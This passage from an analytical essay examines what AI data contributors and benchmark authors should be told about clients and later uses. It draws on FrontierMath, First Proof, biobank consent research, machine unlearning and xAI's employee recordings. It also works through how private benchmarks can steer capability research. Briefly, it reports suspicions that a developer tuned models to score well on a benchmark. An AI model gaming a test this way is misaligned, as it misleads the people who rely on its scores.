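This arrangement has drawbacks. The questions could not serve as a test again once they were public, and Abouzaid and colleagues considered ten too few for a proper benchmark. They also could not control how people used the questions. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems a person had picked the best of several attempts to present, and that its process was not as clean as it would have liked. The protection was also imperfect, because the organisers had tried the questions on commercial models beforehand. They switched off data sharing, but Google would still keep the queries for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

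First Proof had no client to disclose in its first round. The second round, in June 2026, is the better comparison with FrontierMath because AI companies helped pay for it. By then, a nonprofit foundation oversaw First Proof, which sought unrestricted donations from companies whose systems it might test. It received money from Anthropic and OpenAI, named both, and used the donations to create the problems and assess the solutions, including modest research funding for referees. None of the money went to the editors or directors.

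The problems stayed private until after the tests. Authors could discuss them with an AI system only if its provider kept no data, so the organisers did not try them on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in advance. First Proof then ran four AI systems on machines it controlled, and on 10 June it published the problems, solutions, referee reports and logs, with each author's name next to their problem. Publicly listing donors in June doesn't replace telling authors in the spring, when they were deciding whether to take part. But the project shows that organisers can keep a test's problems secret and still publicly name its AI donors.

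First Proof's problems had to stay secret for only a few months, while Epoch wants to reuse FrontierMath for years. Some tests need no secret answers. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, so there were no answers to leak. AI systems had to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The drawback is that the test was too hard to separate four of the five models tested, which solved none of the problems. The fifth solved 3 per cent.

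### Commercial plans and national security

An AI company may not want competitors to know that it is buying thousands of chemistry problems, since the order reveals a weakness in its model and a plan to fix it. Google reportedly broke with Scale AI over this kind of risk. The company needs to protect the link between its name and the details of the order. It is natural to hide the name, since contributors need the details to do the work.

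Commercial secrecy is a fair reason to keep a client's name from rivals and the public. It hardly justifies keeping the name from a few dozen specialists who have already signed NDAs, but it is a stronger reason with 30,000 contractors, because a leak is much more likely. It does little to justify hiding the purpose of the work, since telling contributors that they will help train a language model reveals almost nothing to a competitor. It also can't justify secrecy when the client is only worried that contributors would refuse, because the client would then be hiding the information they would base that decision on.

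National security can justify hiding much more, including what analysts are looking for and where, but it doesn't necessarily justify hiding from workers that they are helping the military. The United States faced this question over classified research on people, after the Atomic Energy Commission had carried out radiation experiments on subjects without their knowledge. President Bill Clinton responded with a 1997 memorandum, *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research*, which was printed in the Federal Register with the recommendations he had received. These were to obtain informed consent from every subject, name the sponsoring agency, say that the project involved classified research, and have an independent panel with security clearances check that subjects had enough information. Clinton adopted the recommendations with some modifications and prohibited waivers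 of consent.

Department of Energy lawyers concluded in 2015 that the policy was still in effect (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). It covers research subjects, so it doesn't apply to most annotators. Still, if people in a classified experiment can be told that it is classified, a labeller can usually be told that her images may have a military use.

Defence agencies don't always need anonymity. First Proof (2026) lists DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, among the supporters of its third round, held in October. The case for hiding an agency's name is strongest when the name itself would reveal a secret. For example, if contributors know that an intelligence service ordered transcriptions of a rare dialect, they may be able to work out where it is listening. In such a case, the vendor could withhold the name and say only that the client works in defence or intelligence. If even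 this would reveal too much, the agency should use people with security clearances instead of a public platform.

### Bias

People sometimes answer differently when they know who is asking. A bank's customers may be kinder about its service if they know the bank commissioned the survey. The Market Research Society, a British professional body, warned in a policy note that naming the client up front can bias responses and spoil comparisons over time (MRS, 2018). EFAMRO and Esomar (2026), which represent the research industry, asked European regulators to recognise "blind" commercial studies as a legitimate way to reduce bias.

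Avoiding biased answers can justify withholding the client's name from survey respondents, but not the survey's subject or purpose, because the society's *Code of Conduct 2023* requires members to be transparent about both. Researchers can often reveal the name later. Kolawole's *Naming the end client* explains that when researchers contact people from a client's customer database, the code requires them to reveal where the personal data came from at "an appropriate point".

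Bias is a serious worry in AI preference ratings. A rater who knows that one of two replies came from the client's model might favour it, or mark it down out of resentment. The simplest remedy is to conceal which model wrote which reply. First Proof did much the same in June. Its 30 referees graded solutions under names such as Ocelot and Badger and didn't know which AI system each name stood for. They could know that OpenAI was a donor without knowing which solutions were OpenAI's.

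The argument that secrecy prevents bias is weak for someone writing a mathematics problem, because knowing the sponsor's name doesn't change whether a proof is correct. It may make her less willing to share her best idea, but she is entitled to decide whether to contribute.

### Telling contributors more without telling everyone

A vendor should at least tell contributors what kind of sponsor is paying and what access it will have. Saying "An AI company is funding this benchmark and will receive most of the answers" would have addressed much of the FrontierMath complaint, and by Epoch's official account, the contract allowed it to disclose at least that an AI company was the funder. This kind of description is enough for a contributor who objects to all AI companies or all military clients, but not for a lawyer who is suing one particular company. She could give the vendor a list of clients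 she can't work for, and the vendor could check it without revealing who the client is.

Contributors learn more if they are told the client's name under an NDA. The FrontierMath mathematicians were already under NDAs covering the problems, so extending these to OpenAI's name would have been simple if OpenAI had agreed. This approach works best for small groups of experts, because leaks are more likely on a large platform. It also restricts the contributor, who can't warn a colleague about the client or ask what others have heard about it. An NDA that covered only the client's name, and only until a set date, would restrict her less.

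Where secrecy is temporary, as with a product launch or a blind rating study, the vendor can reveal the client afterwards and let contributors withdraw their work. It should say at the start that it is withholding the client's name and when it will reveal it. Contributors who withdraw need to keep their pay, because otherwise only people who can afford to lose a week's wages could use the right. They also need to be able to withdraw before the client receives the data or trains on it. By the time OpenAI allowed disclosure, it was too late for a FrontierMath contributor who objected to keep her problems from the company.

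## How much can contributors be told about later uses of their work?

Suppose a vendor pays a radiologist to outline tumours on 200 chest scans, and truthfully tells her that a software company will use the outlines to train a tool for spotting cancer. The company may also use them to train next year's tool. If the contract allows it, the vendor can sell copies to an insurer that wants to check claims, or to a developer that mixes them with a million other images to train a general-purpose model. That model may then label new scans that are used to train another model. Nobody could have told the radiologist about all these uses when she signed, because some of the buyers had not thought of them yet.

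The vendor could still have told her more than the name of its first client. It knows what rights it is taking from her, whether it sells the same data more than once, and which kinds of customer it turns away. If its licence allows resale for any purpose, it can tell her that before she starts, even though the sales are years off.

### What withdrawal can achieve

If the radiologist objects to a use that nobody foresaw, she might want to withdraw her outlines. How much this would achieve depends on how widely they have been shared.

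The vendor can delete a contributor's files before delivering them. After delivery but before training, the client can delete them too, as long as each file still carries a code that leads back to her. If the vendor removes all these codes, it protects her privacy but makes her files impossible to find. Any other buyers would also have to delete their copies, and nobody can recall a public dataset that strangers have downloaded.

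Training makes withdrawal much harder. Each batch of examples slightly changes many of the model's weights, and later batches change the same weights again. No particular weight holds the radiologist's work, so the company can't take it out. The only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it.

Retraining a large language model from scratch would be extremely expensive, and no company is likely to do it to remove one person's data. But companies often add expert data during fine-tuning. A company that has kept a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can repeat only the later stages, at much lower cost. If the contributor supplied preference ratings, the company would have to retrain the reward model without them and then retrain the main model. It might reasonably agree to leave out her data at the next planned update, when it will be doing this work anyway.

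Researchers are also developing "machine unlearning", which alters a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. One common method trains the model to do badly on the withdrawn examples while preserving its performance on everything else. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that unlearning can guarantee removal. Models that seemed to have lost information have often recovered it after a little more training, which suggests that it was still there.

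It is also hard to check whether a model has unlearned ordinary expert work. Someone who wants a model to forget her home address can test it by asking for the address. But the radiologist's outlines only slightly improved a skill that the model also learned from thousands of other outlines, so she would probably notice no difference if the company removed their influence.

Benchmark problems are easier to withdraw, because the organisers can drop them from the test. But the published scores remain, and a developer's staff will still know what they learned from studying a problem.

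After training, a contributor who withdraws can realistically expect only to keep her work out of the next model and the next sale. A vendor that promises she can "withdraw at any time" should explain this and tell her when training is due to start.

### Consent to uses that nobody has planned

Biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health data for research, have a similar problem because they often collect samples years before anyone designs the studies that will use them. *Recommendations for the development of Egyptian human biobanking ethical guidelines* describes four kinds of consent that biobanks use, all of which could be adapted to annotation.

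Under specific consent, the biobank describes one study, the donor agrees to it, and the biobank must ask again before using the sample in another. In the radiologist's case, the vendor would name the cancer tool and its maker. Before selling her outlines to the insurer, the vendor would write to her for permission, and would leave them out of the sale if she refused or didn't reply. This would give her a lot of control, but a vendor with 30,000 contributors would have to send many of these requests.

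With broad consent, the donor agrees once to a described range of research, and an ethics committee typically approves each later study. The radiologist might agree to "training and testing AI systems for medical diagnosis", which would cover next year's tool but not the insurer's. Blanket consent, by contrast, places no restrictions on use.

Someone has to decide whether a new use falls within the range, and a vendor that judges its own sales has an obvious reason to decide that it does. Even a well-run biobank can define the range too loosely. *Consent and its discontents* argues that UK Biobank, a large British store of health data and samples, described its purpose as health research in the public interest without making clear which uses this allowed. Participants' consent may therefore not have been meaningful.

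With tiered consent, the donor permits some uses at the start, and the biobank has to ask again about others. The radiologist might tick boxes for hospital software and general-purpose models but leave insurance and military work blank. The vendor would store her answers with each outline and check them before every sale. Her answers would also have to stay with the data when it is resold, so each contract must require the buyer to impose the same limits on the next buyer.

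With dynamic consent, the donor uses an online account to give broad consent or approve studies one at a time, and can change her mind later. The radiologist would get a message that an insurer wanted her outlines, with a deadline for her answer. Annotation platforms are well placed to offer this because their workers already log in to find tasks. But people leave platforms or lose access to their accounts, so the vendor would need to say in advance what it will do if a contributor doesn't answer.

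### What donors object to

Members of the Havasupai tribe in the United States gave blood for diabetes research. Their consent covered any "behavioral/medical" research, and scientists later used the samples to look for genetic causes of schizophrenia. The donors were angry when they found out. *The moral concerns of biobank donors* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) points out that the schizophrenia research would arguably have done the donors no harm if they had never learned of it. The paper calls such a concern a "non-welfare interest", meaning a moral, religious or cultural interest in how others use one's donation, apart from any risk to oneself.

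The best-known measurement of such interests is a US survey from June 2014, reported in *Moral concerns and the willingness to donate to a research biobank* (Tomlinson, De Vries and colleagues, JAMA, 2015). The researchers analysed answers from 1,599 adults in a nationally representative panel. Respondents read about an imaginary biobank where a committee reviewed every study, and 68 per cent said they would donate for any research the committee allowed, without further consent. The researchers then explained that some studies might conflict with donors' beliefs, and asked about seven kinds of research in turn, each time asking whether respondents would still agree to donate if their samples might be used for it.

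| Possible use of the sample | Willing to donate |
|---|---|
| None specified | 68% |
| Making stem cells with the donor's genetic code | 70.1% |
| Growing human organs in pigs for transplants | 64.2% |
| Tracing the evolution and origins of ethnic groups | 64.0% |
| Finding genes that make some people more violent | 58.1% |
| Making vaccines against new biological weapons, which might involve developing such weapons | 56.5% |
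| Earning patents and profits for companies | 55.2% |
| Developing safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% |

Every difference from the first figure was statistically significant except the small rise for stem cells. Of the people who had been willing at first, 70 per cent were unwilling in at least one scenario. No single use lowered overall willingness by more than 19 points, so people evidently objected to different things, and a biobank could not have satisfied most of those who became unwilling by ruling out abortion research.

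The survey has limits. The respondents were not actually donating tissue, and the researchers had just reminded them that people might object. Some scenarios also came with a warning, for example that research on violence could increase prejudice.

Related surveys have produced widely varying results, though none of those described here repeats the 2014 survey exactly. When Tomlinson, Kaplowitz and Faulkner showed morally sensitive projects to 683 Michigan residents, their willingness to donate fell, but more than 85 per cent still would. In *Attitudes of blood and plasma donors towards biobanking for longitudinal health research*, 99 per cent of Dutch blood donors said they would probably or definitely agree to a biobank storing their samples. *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* found that only 15 per cent would donate cells under broad consent if the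 cells might be grown into organoids, small clumps of brain tissue. Another 36 per cent would not, and most of the rest said it depended. The gap is not surprising, because blood donors already trust the organisation that takes their blood, and brain organoids trouble many people.

Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, studied real decisions by 18,212 participants in a genetic screening programme for couples in Australia. Participants could give broad consent to future research or answer ten questions about what they would allow. Only 23.5 per cent answered any of the questions. Of those who did, 78 per cent let universities use their samples and data, but only 34 per cent let commercial organisations do so, and 57.5 per cent wanted to be told every time someone received their data.

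The other 76.5 per cent were not necessarily happy with broad consent. Among those who enrolled through the study's website and made no choices, 91 per cent never opened the page with the questions. Staff guided a pilot group of 132 people through the questions, and all of them made choices, saying yes about as often as the people who had found the page themselves. A vendor that hides these options in a settings menu therefore learns little about what contributors want from how few people use them.

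The Australian couples could also change their answers, and 282 people did. About 60 per cent of the changes on the website came within an hour of the first answer, and the most common change was from "unsure" to "yes". If annotators behaved similarly, vendors using dynamic consent would not face many withdrawals.

Asking permission for every study is unpopular too. The 2014 survey also asked about ways of obtaining consent, and *Understanding the Public’s Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) reports that 44 per cent found blanket consent unacceptable and 43 per cent rejected a new request for every study. Fewer people rejected the compromises, with 29 per cent against blanket consent with information about current projects and a right to withdraw, and 35 per cent against a version that let donors choose from a short list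 of types of research to exclude. Focus groups of UK Biobank members in *The research relationship* did not want further requests at all and thought the biobank should take responsibility for the ethics.

Most contributors to AI data face no physical risk from later uses of their work, but the surveys show that many people still care what they help to bring about, as Krystal Kauffman did when she stopped marking border crossings. The survey results on commercial use are especially relevant because AI data is normally used commercially.

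The comparison between donors and annotators has weak points. Blood is more personal than an outline on a scan, and people who donate it for medical research may feel let down by commercial use in a way that someone selling her work would not. But a blood donor contributes no skill or judgement, while the radiologist's judgement is what the insurer wants to buy. The surveys are good evidence that objections to later uses are common, but they can't show how many annotators share them or how much pay they would give up to act on them.

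### Reluctant contributors

In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) asked 12 people in and around AI development about this more directly, in interviews of about an hour each: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. From the interviews, they identified a type they call the "reluctant data contributor", someone who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had enough information and the chance to decide.

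Sabrina, a volunteer moderator for an online community, knew that developers trained language models on data from the site. She did not want to contribute to this, but her only alternative was to leave a community she cared about. She told researchers that they shouldn't take her continued work as consent. She also said that many of her fellow moderators didn't think about AI training at all.

Fiona, a paid content moderator, had a contract but did not realise that her work was training an AI system. In her interviews, the company called the job "slightly challenging" and showed her samples. She ended up watching gruesome videos of the war in her home country. She had consented to moderation in general and had no way to withdraw that consent for those videos.

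Falen, who annotates mental health sessions for an AI company, contributed willingly. She knew what the model was for and thought it would help therapists. If a session was too upsetting, she could refuse it and get another. This is a simple form of dynamic consent, though it covers the material she works on and not later uses of her labels.

Twelve interviews can't show how common reluctance is, especially since Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, where people with strong views on AI are easy to find. Their claim that many uninformed contributors would refuse if they knew more is also partly a guess, since Sabrina spoke for herself and could only describe what her colleagues didn't know. The study is more useful for showing why continued participation is poor evidence of consent.

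It also includes an objection to long consent forms from Katie, a former Mechanical Turk worker, who said most workers skip them because reading them is unpaid. She wants short forms that state the intended use of the data.

### The xAI recordings

In April 2025 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, asked its AI tutors for recordings of their faces and voices. Tutors are employees who rate replies and do other training work. Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data* and MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion* summarise the Wall Street Journal's report.

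According to these accounts, a company lawyer, Lily Lim, told a staff meeting that xAI was developing avatars for Grok users to talk to, and that it needed biometric data to teach the avatars to act and look like people in conversation. xAI had already asked tutors to sign a form giving it "a perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free license" to use their likeness. Nobody at the meeting said explicitly whether tutors could opt out. A week later, tutors received a note calling such data "a job requirement".

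About three months after the meeting, xAI launched two avatars, including Ani, an anime-style companion whom users could dress in lingerie and prompt to make sexually explicit comments. Some of the employees who had supplied recordings were reportedly put off by how sexualised she was. When asked about the Journal's report, an xAI spokesperson replied, "Legacy Media Lies," without saying which details the company disputes.

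xAI had told the tutors that the recordings would train avatars, and by the Journal's account they did. The tutors could more plausibly complain that "avatars" was too vague than that xAI changed the use. A tutor who pictured a talking customer-service assistant would have had little reason to expect Ani. The published accounts don't establish whether xAI had already decided in April to make a sexualised companion. If it had, it left out a fact that many people would want to know before letting xAI record their faces. Otherwise, it could still have gone back to the tutors before using their recordings for one.

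Under tiered consent, a tutor could have allowed ordinary assistants and excluded romantic or sexual characters. The licence gave tutors no such choice, had no end date, and allowed the recordings to be sublicensed to other companies. *Expanding the boundaries of previously obtained informed consent in research* reports interviews with participants in a breast-screening study, who wanted to choose who could receive their data and when their consent would expire. Those options would have suited the tutors too, but no consent model would have helped much if refusing meant risking their jobs.

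xAI made a narrower request in 2026. It offered employees $420 for their tax returns, to improve Grok's ability to handle taxes before the April filing deadline. Employees had a specific purpose and a price to consider, which made this offer easier to judge than the request for their faces, though Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026) reported that the money had not arrived two months later.

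That August, Elon Musk told SpaceX employees that the company would train Grok on the "sum total" of its information, including their work (Fortune, 2026). Some SpaceX engineers probably wrote design reports long before Grok existed. Nobody could have told them about Grok at the time, but SpaceX can still tell them which reports it plans to use and let them object before training starts.

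## Can anyone say how a contribution will affect AI capabilities?

SpaceX can tell an engineer which of her reports it will use to train Grok, but it would find it much harder to say how much they will improve Grok's engineering ability. To find out, it would have to train the same model with and without her reports and compare the two, and it can't do that before she decides whether to object.

A mathematician may also help a developer build a better model, or build it sooner, even if her problem never enters a training set.

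### Four routes from a contribution to a better model

A contribution can most obviously affect AI capabilities when a company trains a model directly on the contributor's examples. This is what most people have in mind when they ask a company not to train on a benchmark.

A developer can also use the examples to choose between versions of a model. Companies save copies, called checkpoints, during training and often train several variants with different settings. If one variant solves 24 per cent of a set of hard problems and another solves 33 per cent, the developer will probably keep the better one. The problems then affect which model the public gets, even though no weights were changed in response to them.

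Frequent testing can guide research in the same way. The staff make a change, run the test, keep the change if the score rises, and try another. AI researchers call this hill climbing, and they can do much of it on small, cheap models. *Some Lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath Debacle*, by the LessWrong user 7vik, suggests that OpenAI could also have used FrontierMath to check a "process reward model", which some developers train to score each step of an argument as well as the final answer. OpenAI could have tested whether the reasoning this model scored highly led to correct answers, and then used it to train other models. 7vik did not claim that OpenAI had done this.

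Finally, a benchmark can draw money and attention to a skill. Companies can compete over their scores on a famous test, and managers may put more staff and computing power into raising them. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, highlights a 98 per cent score on FrontierMath's hardest tier in its opening paragraphs.

A developer can keep a promise not to train on a benchmark and still use it to choose between model versions, steer research and advertise its score. A broader promise not to use the problems to guide development, like the one an OpenAI employee gave for o1 and o3, would also rule out the first two uses. No promise from the developer can stop its rivals from reacting to a published score.

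### What a large test set can detect

A benchmark with more problems is more useful for choosing between versions of a model, other things being equal, because scores on small tests are noisy. If a model solves 25 per cent of problems of a certain kind, its score on a test of *n* such problems will typically be off by about √(0.25 × 0.75 / *n*) through luck. This is called the standard error, and for 250 problems it is 2.7 percentage points.

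Two scores both contain luck, so the gap between them is noisier than either. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically reliable if two equally good models would produce one that large no more than 5 per cent of the time. For two independent scores near 25 per cent, the gap must exceed about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / *n*).

That comes to 7.6 points for 250 problems and 17 points for 50. A developer with 250 problems could reliably tell a model that scores 25 per cent from one that scores 33 per cent, but with 50 problems it couldn't be sure that a model scoring 40 per cent was better than one scoring 25 per cent.

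Epoch AI reports standard errors of about this size. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38 per cent on 290 of the easier FrontierMath problems, with a standard error of 3 points, and 19 per cent on 48 of the hardest, with a standard error of 6 points.

Few single changes to a training method will raise a score by 8 points, so comparing independent scores on 250 problems would miss most improvements. But a developer that holds the problems can run both versions of the model on the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question in this way, because some problems are hard for every model and others are easy for every model. The developer can learn which version is better only from the problems that one version solves and the other doesn't.

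If the two versions disagree in this way on a share *d* of the problems, the gap must exceed about 1.96 × √(*d* / *n*). Two unrelated models that each solve 25 per cent would disagree on 37.5 per cent of problems, which gives the same answer as before. Two versions of one model usually disagree less often, so suppose they disagree on 10 per cent.

| Comparison | Reliable gap, 250 problems | Reliable gap, 50 problems |
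|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | 7.6 points | 17.0 points |
| Same problems, 10 per cent disagreement | 3.9 points | 8.8 points |

With 250 problems, the two versions would get different results on 25, and the better one would have to solve about ten more of those than the other.

A model may also solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so the developer can reduce the noise further by averaging several attempts at each problem. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that, in controlled experiments, combining pairing with averaging let researchers detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could. A company that holds the problems can repeat the test as often as its computing budget allows, but an outside company that gets one score from Epoch after each release can neither pair results nor average repeated attempts.

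The thresholds in the table are minimums. A true improvement of exactly 3.9 points would pass the test only about half the time, and the developer would need a true improvement of about 5.6 points to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing it. Published error estimates may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations understate their standard errors by 40 to 60 per cent. If that were true of FrontierMath, the 3.9-point threshold would rise to between 6.5 and 10 points.

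Frequent testing can also mislead the developer. If 20 versions would each solve 25 per cent of problems in the long run, and luck affected each one separately, the best would score about 30 per cent on a test of 250 problems. The developer would choose that version and report a 5-point gain, although it was no better than the other 19. Frequent access to a benchmark can therefore raise the score by more than it raises the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

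### What added data has done in experiments

Companies that buy expert data seldom publish comparisons of the same model trained with and without it. Academic researchers have made such comparisons with smaller models, though mostly using problems they collected rather than commissioned.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) took about 59,000 existing problems, mostly in mathematics and science, and selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. A Google model wrote the worked solutions. After fine-tuning on these problems and solutions, an Alibaba model of moderate size improved from 84 to 93 per cent on a 500-question mathematics test, well beyond the 4 points or so that luck could explain, and from 8 to 15 correct answers on a 30-question school competition.

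The same model got 11 right on the competition after training on 1,000 problems chosen at random from the collection, and 16 after training on all 59,000. Thirty questions are too few to separate 11 from 15 with much confidence. Still, the other 58,000 problems seem to have added very little, so one more good problem from an expert may add a lot to a small collection and almost nothing to a large one.

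Pan, Wang, Neubig and colleagues (2025) built SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 practice tasks based on real programming jobs. In each task, an agent has to repair software, and automatic tests check the repair. After they fine-tuned a model on 491 successful attempts at such tasks, the share of repairs it could complete in a separate set of 500 rose from 7 to 20.6 per cent.

These experiments show that a few hundred or a thousand good examples can noticeably change a model that is weak at a task, but not what a paid specialist adds to one of the leading models of 2026, which has already trained on far more.

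Company announcements cover the leading models but don't isolate the effect of the data. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's professional skills partly to "targeted training for professional environments", and reports that the model scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, against 18.1 per cent for its predecessor. On the company's internal design tasks, the score rose only from 47.4 to 50 per cent. The new model also differed in its initial training, reinforcement learning and ability to use a computer. A banker who built practice tasks for it could not work out from these numbers how much of the gain came from all such tasks or from her own.

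### Estimating one person's share

The most direct way to measure one person's contribution is to leave her work out, retrain the model and see how much the score falls. This is expensive, and it can give a misleading answer when contributors' work overlaps. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent without the work of two chemists, and 64 per cent with the work of either one or both. Removing one chemist's work alone leaves the score at 64 per cent, so by this method each contributed nothing, although together they added 4 percentage points.

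The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids this. It averages what a person adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Each chemist adds 4 points if she comes first and nothing if she comes second, so each gets credit for 2. But 20 contributors can form more than a million combinations, and a full calculation would require training a model for each. Researchers instead sample some combinations or use much smaller models.

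Influence functions estimate a training example's effect without retraining the model. Roughly, the researcher calculates which way the example pushes the model's weights, and whether a push in that direction would make a particular test answer more or less likely. This can be a good way to find the training examples most relevant to an answer. It is less reliable for estimating what would happen without them, because it assumes that small changes to the weights have simple effects, which is often untrue of large language models. Developers also train models in several stages, so early data can change what the model learns from later data.

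The noise described above limits all three methods. Suppose one person's data raises a model's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, and the versions trained with and without it differ on 2 per cent of test problems. The developer would need about 77,000 problems to detect the difference reliably, and FrontierMath has 338. A developer can therefore measure the effect of a large batch much more easily than the effect of one person's data.

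These methods also cover only direct training. They can't measure the effect of a mathematician's problem that led a research team to drop a bad idea, or of a mathematician's benchmark that led a company to spend more on mathematics. Only someone with the model and its training data can use them properly, which rules out the contributor and usually the vendor.

### Did FrontierMath speed things up?

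When OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems became public in January 2025, people on LessWrong argued, without measurements, about whether the benchmark had brought dangerous AI systems closer. They disagreed about how much a private test helps a developer and what the public got in return.

Those who worried about acceleration were concerned about hill climbing, and generally did not believe that OpenAI had trained on the problems. A commenter under *Some Lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath Debacle* wrote that it would have been fine for Epoch to keep the benchmark private and test only new releases, but that OpenAI could build better systems faster if it could run the test whenever it wanted. Others added that good, difficult tests are scarcer than training data, and that testing many small models and checkpoints helps a developer more than getting a single score for a finished model.

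They are partly right, because a developer that can run about 250 problems on demand can detect improvements that it would miss with 50. But in late 2024 the best published models solved under 2 per cent of FrontierMath. Small experimental models would have solved almost none, so the benchmark would have been little help in choosing between them. It probably became more useful for steering research as models improved.

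A sceptic in the same comments asked why OpenAI needed FrontierMath when it could have set aside some of its own training problems as a test or hired mathematicians directly. The sceptic doubted that this would have taken much longer. 7vik replied that set-aside training problems would not work as well, but conceded that OpenAI could have hired its own mathematicians without much delay if they were equally willing to work for it.

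If many of the FrontierMath mathematicians would have refused to work for OpenAI, then Epoch, by not naming the sponsor, helped OpenAI get problems it would otherwise have struggled to get. If most would have agreed, or if others would have taken their places, the effect on capabilities was small. The doubts that six contributors expressed to Carina Hong are some evidence of reluctance. But mathematicians still came to Epoch's well-paid Berkeley meeting a few months later, when OpenAI's funding was public. OpenAI could evidently find willing mathematicians, so any acceleration was probably modest, though nobody can quantify it.

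Defenders of the project thought public knowledge was worth some acceleration. One argued that how abruptly powerful AI improves after it arrives matters more than when it arrives, and that FrontierMath would probably have little effect on the abruptness. A critic agreed that abruptness mattered more but still thought the extra time was worth more than the information, especially if Epoch published scores without explaining the dangers.

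Forecasters could check their predictions against FrontierMath results. In the survey scored in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but models passed that a year early. Todd (2026) explains in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he had given too little weight to the faster trend in progress since 2024, and that he corrected this by the end of 2025. Being able to correct forecasts in this way is a real benefit, but better forecasts would make people safer only if a government or a safety team acted on them.

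The public could have had this knowledge without OpenAI getting exclusive access. If someone else had paid, Epoch could have kept the problems to itself, tested every company's models and published the scores. The sceptic pointed out that getting the best out of a model is expensive, and that OpenAI had spent roughly $400,000 on another test, the ARC challenge, which is as much as two or three Epoch researchers' salaries. That is a fair reason to want a company's help with computing costs, but a company can help without seeing the solutions. xAI later gave Epoch computing credits to test Grok 4.

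Letting the developer run the test can also leave the public less informed. OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model scored 32 per cent on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI measured 11 per cent. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap above about 8 points on tests of this size. Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different selection of problems. A commenter under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suspected that OpenAI was also tuning its models to score well on the benchmark, at least indirectly. The gap isn't good evidence of that, because such tuning would have tended to raise the model's score whoever ran the test.

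### From 2 per cent to 94

By September 2026 the best score on FrontierMath was 94 per cent, according to Todd. On the revised Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI reports 97.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 87.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Tier 4 now has 41 unpublished problems, so the scores correspond to 40 and 36 correct answers.

Nobody knows how well OpenAI's models would have done if FrontierMath had never existed, so their scores don't show whether OpenAI got what it paid for. Scores also rose quickly on tests with no such arrangement. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the best score went from 24.5 to 72.6 per cent during 2025. Exclusive access was not necessary for a high score on FrontierMath either. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8 per cent on Tier 4, compared with 83 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although Anthropic had no access to OpenAI's FrontierMath problems.

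This doesn't prove that the benchmark had no effect either. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Claude models have tended to be weaker at mathematics than their general ability would suggest, while GPT-6 Astra holds the record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability. OpenAI's access could have contributed to that lead, but so could a decision to spend more on mathematics for other reasons. Anthropic may also have worked harder on mathematics because OpenAI kept publishing FrontierMath scores.

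Epoch can use its holdout problems to test a narrower question, whether OpenAI trained on the solutions it holds. If it did, its models should do better on those problems than on the ones whose solutions Epoch withholds. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42 per cent of the other 53. Chance could easily produce a 10-point gap between groups of those sizes. On Tier 4, the model did worse on the problems OpenAI can see, solving 25 per cent of those 28 and 55 per cent of the other 20. Epoch judged neither gap statistically significant.

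Two earlier models showed no sign of memorised answers on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 accessible problems and 10 of the 20 withheld ones. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, five of them withheld, over two runs described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. These results suggest that OpenAI didn't train the models on the solutions. They can't rule out hill climbing, because if OpenAI had used the benchmark to find better training methods, its models would have improved on the withheld problems too.

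In June 2026, Epoch dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the original problems and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4, which complicates any comparison of scores over time. Because some of the old answers were wrong, a model could solve a problem correctly and get no credit. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 38 per cent on Tier 4 of the old version. Some of the rise since then probably comes from better answer keys, but the published totals don't show how much.

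The errors would also have made FrontierMath a poorer guide for research. If they caused every model to be marked wrong on a third of 250 problems, only about 167 could help a developer choose between versions. This suggests a smaller effect on capabilities, but not necessarily none, because a company can still use a flawed test to guide its research and compete for a higher score on it. High scores can also mislead when a model finds a shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

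### What a client can say in advance

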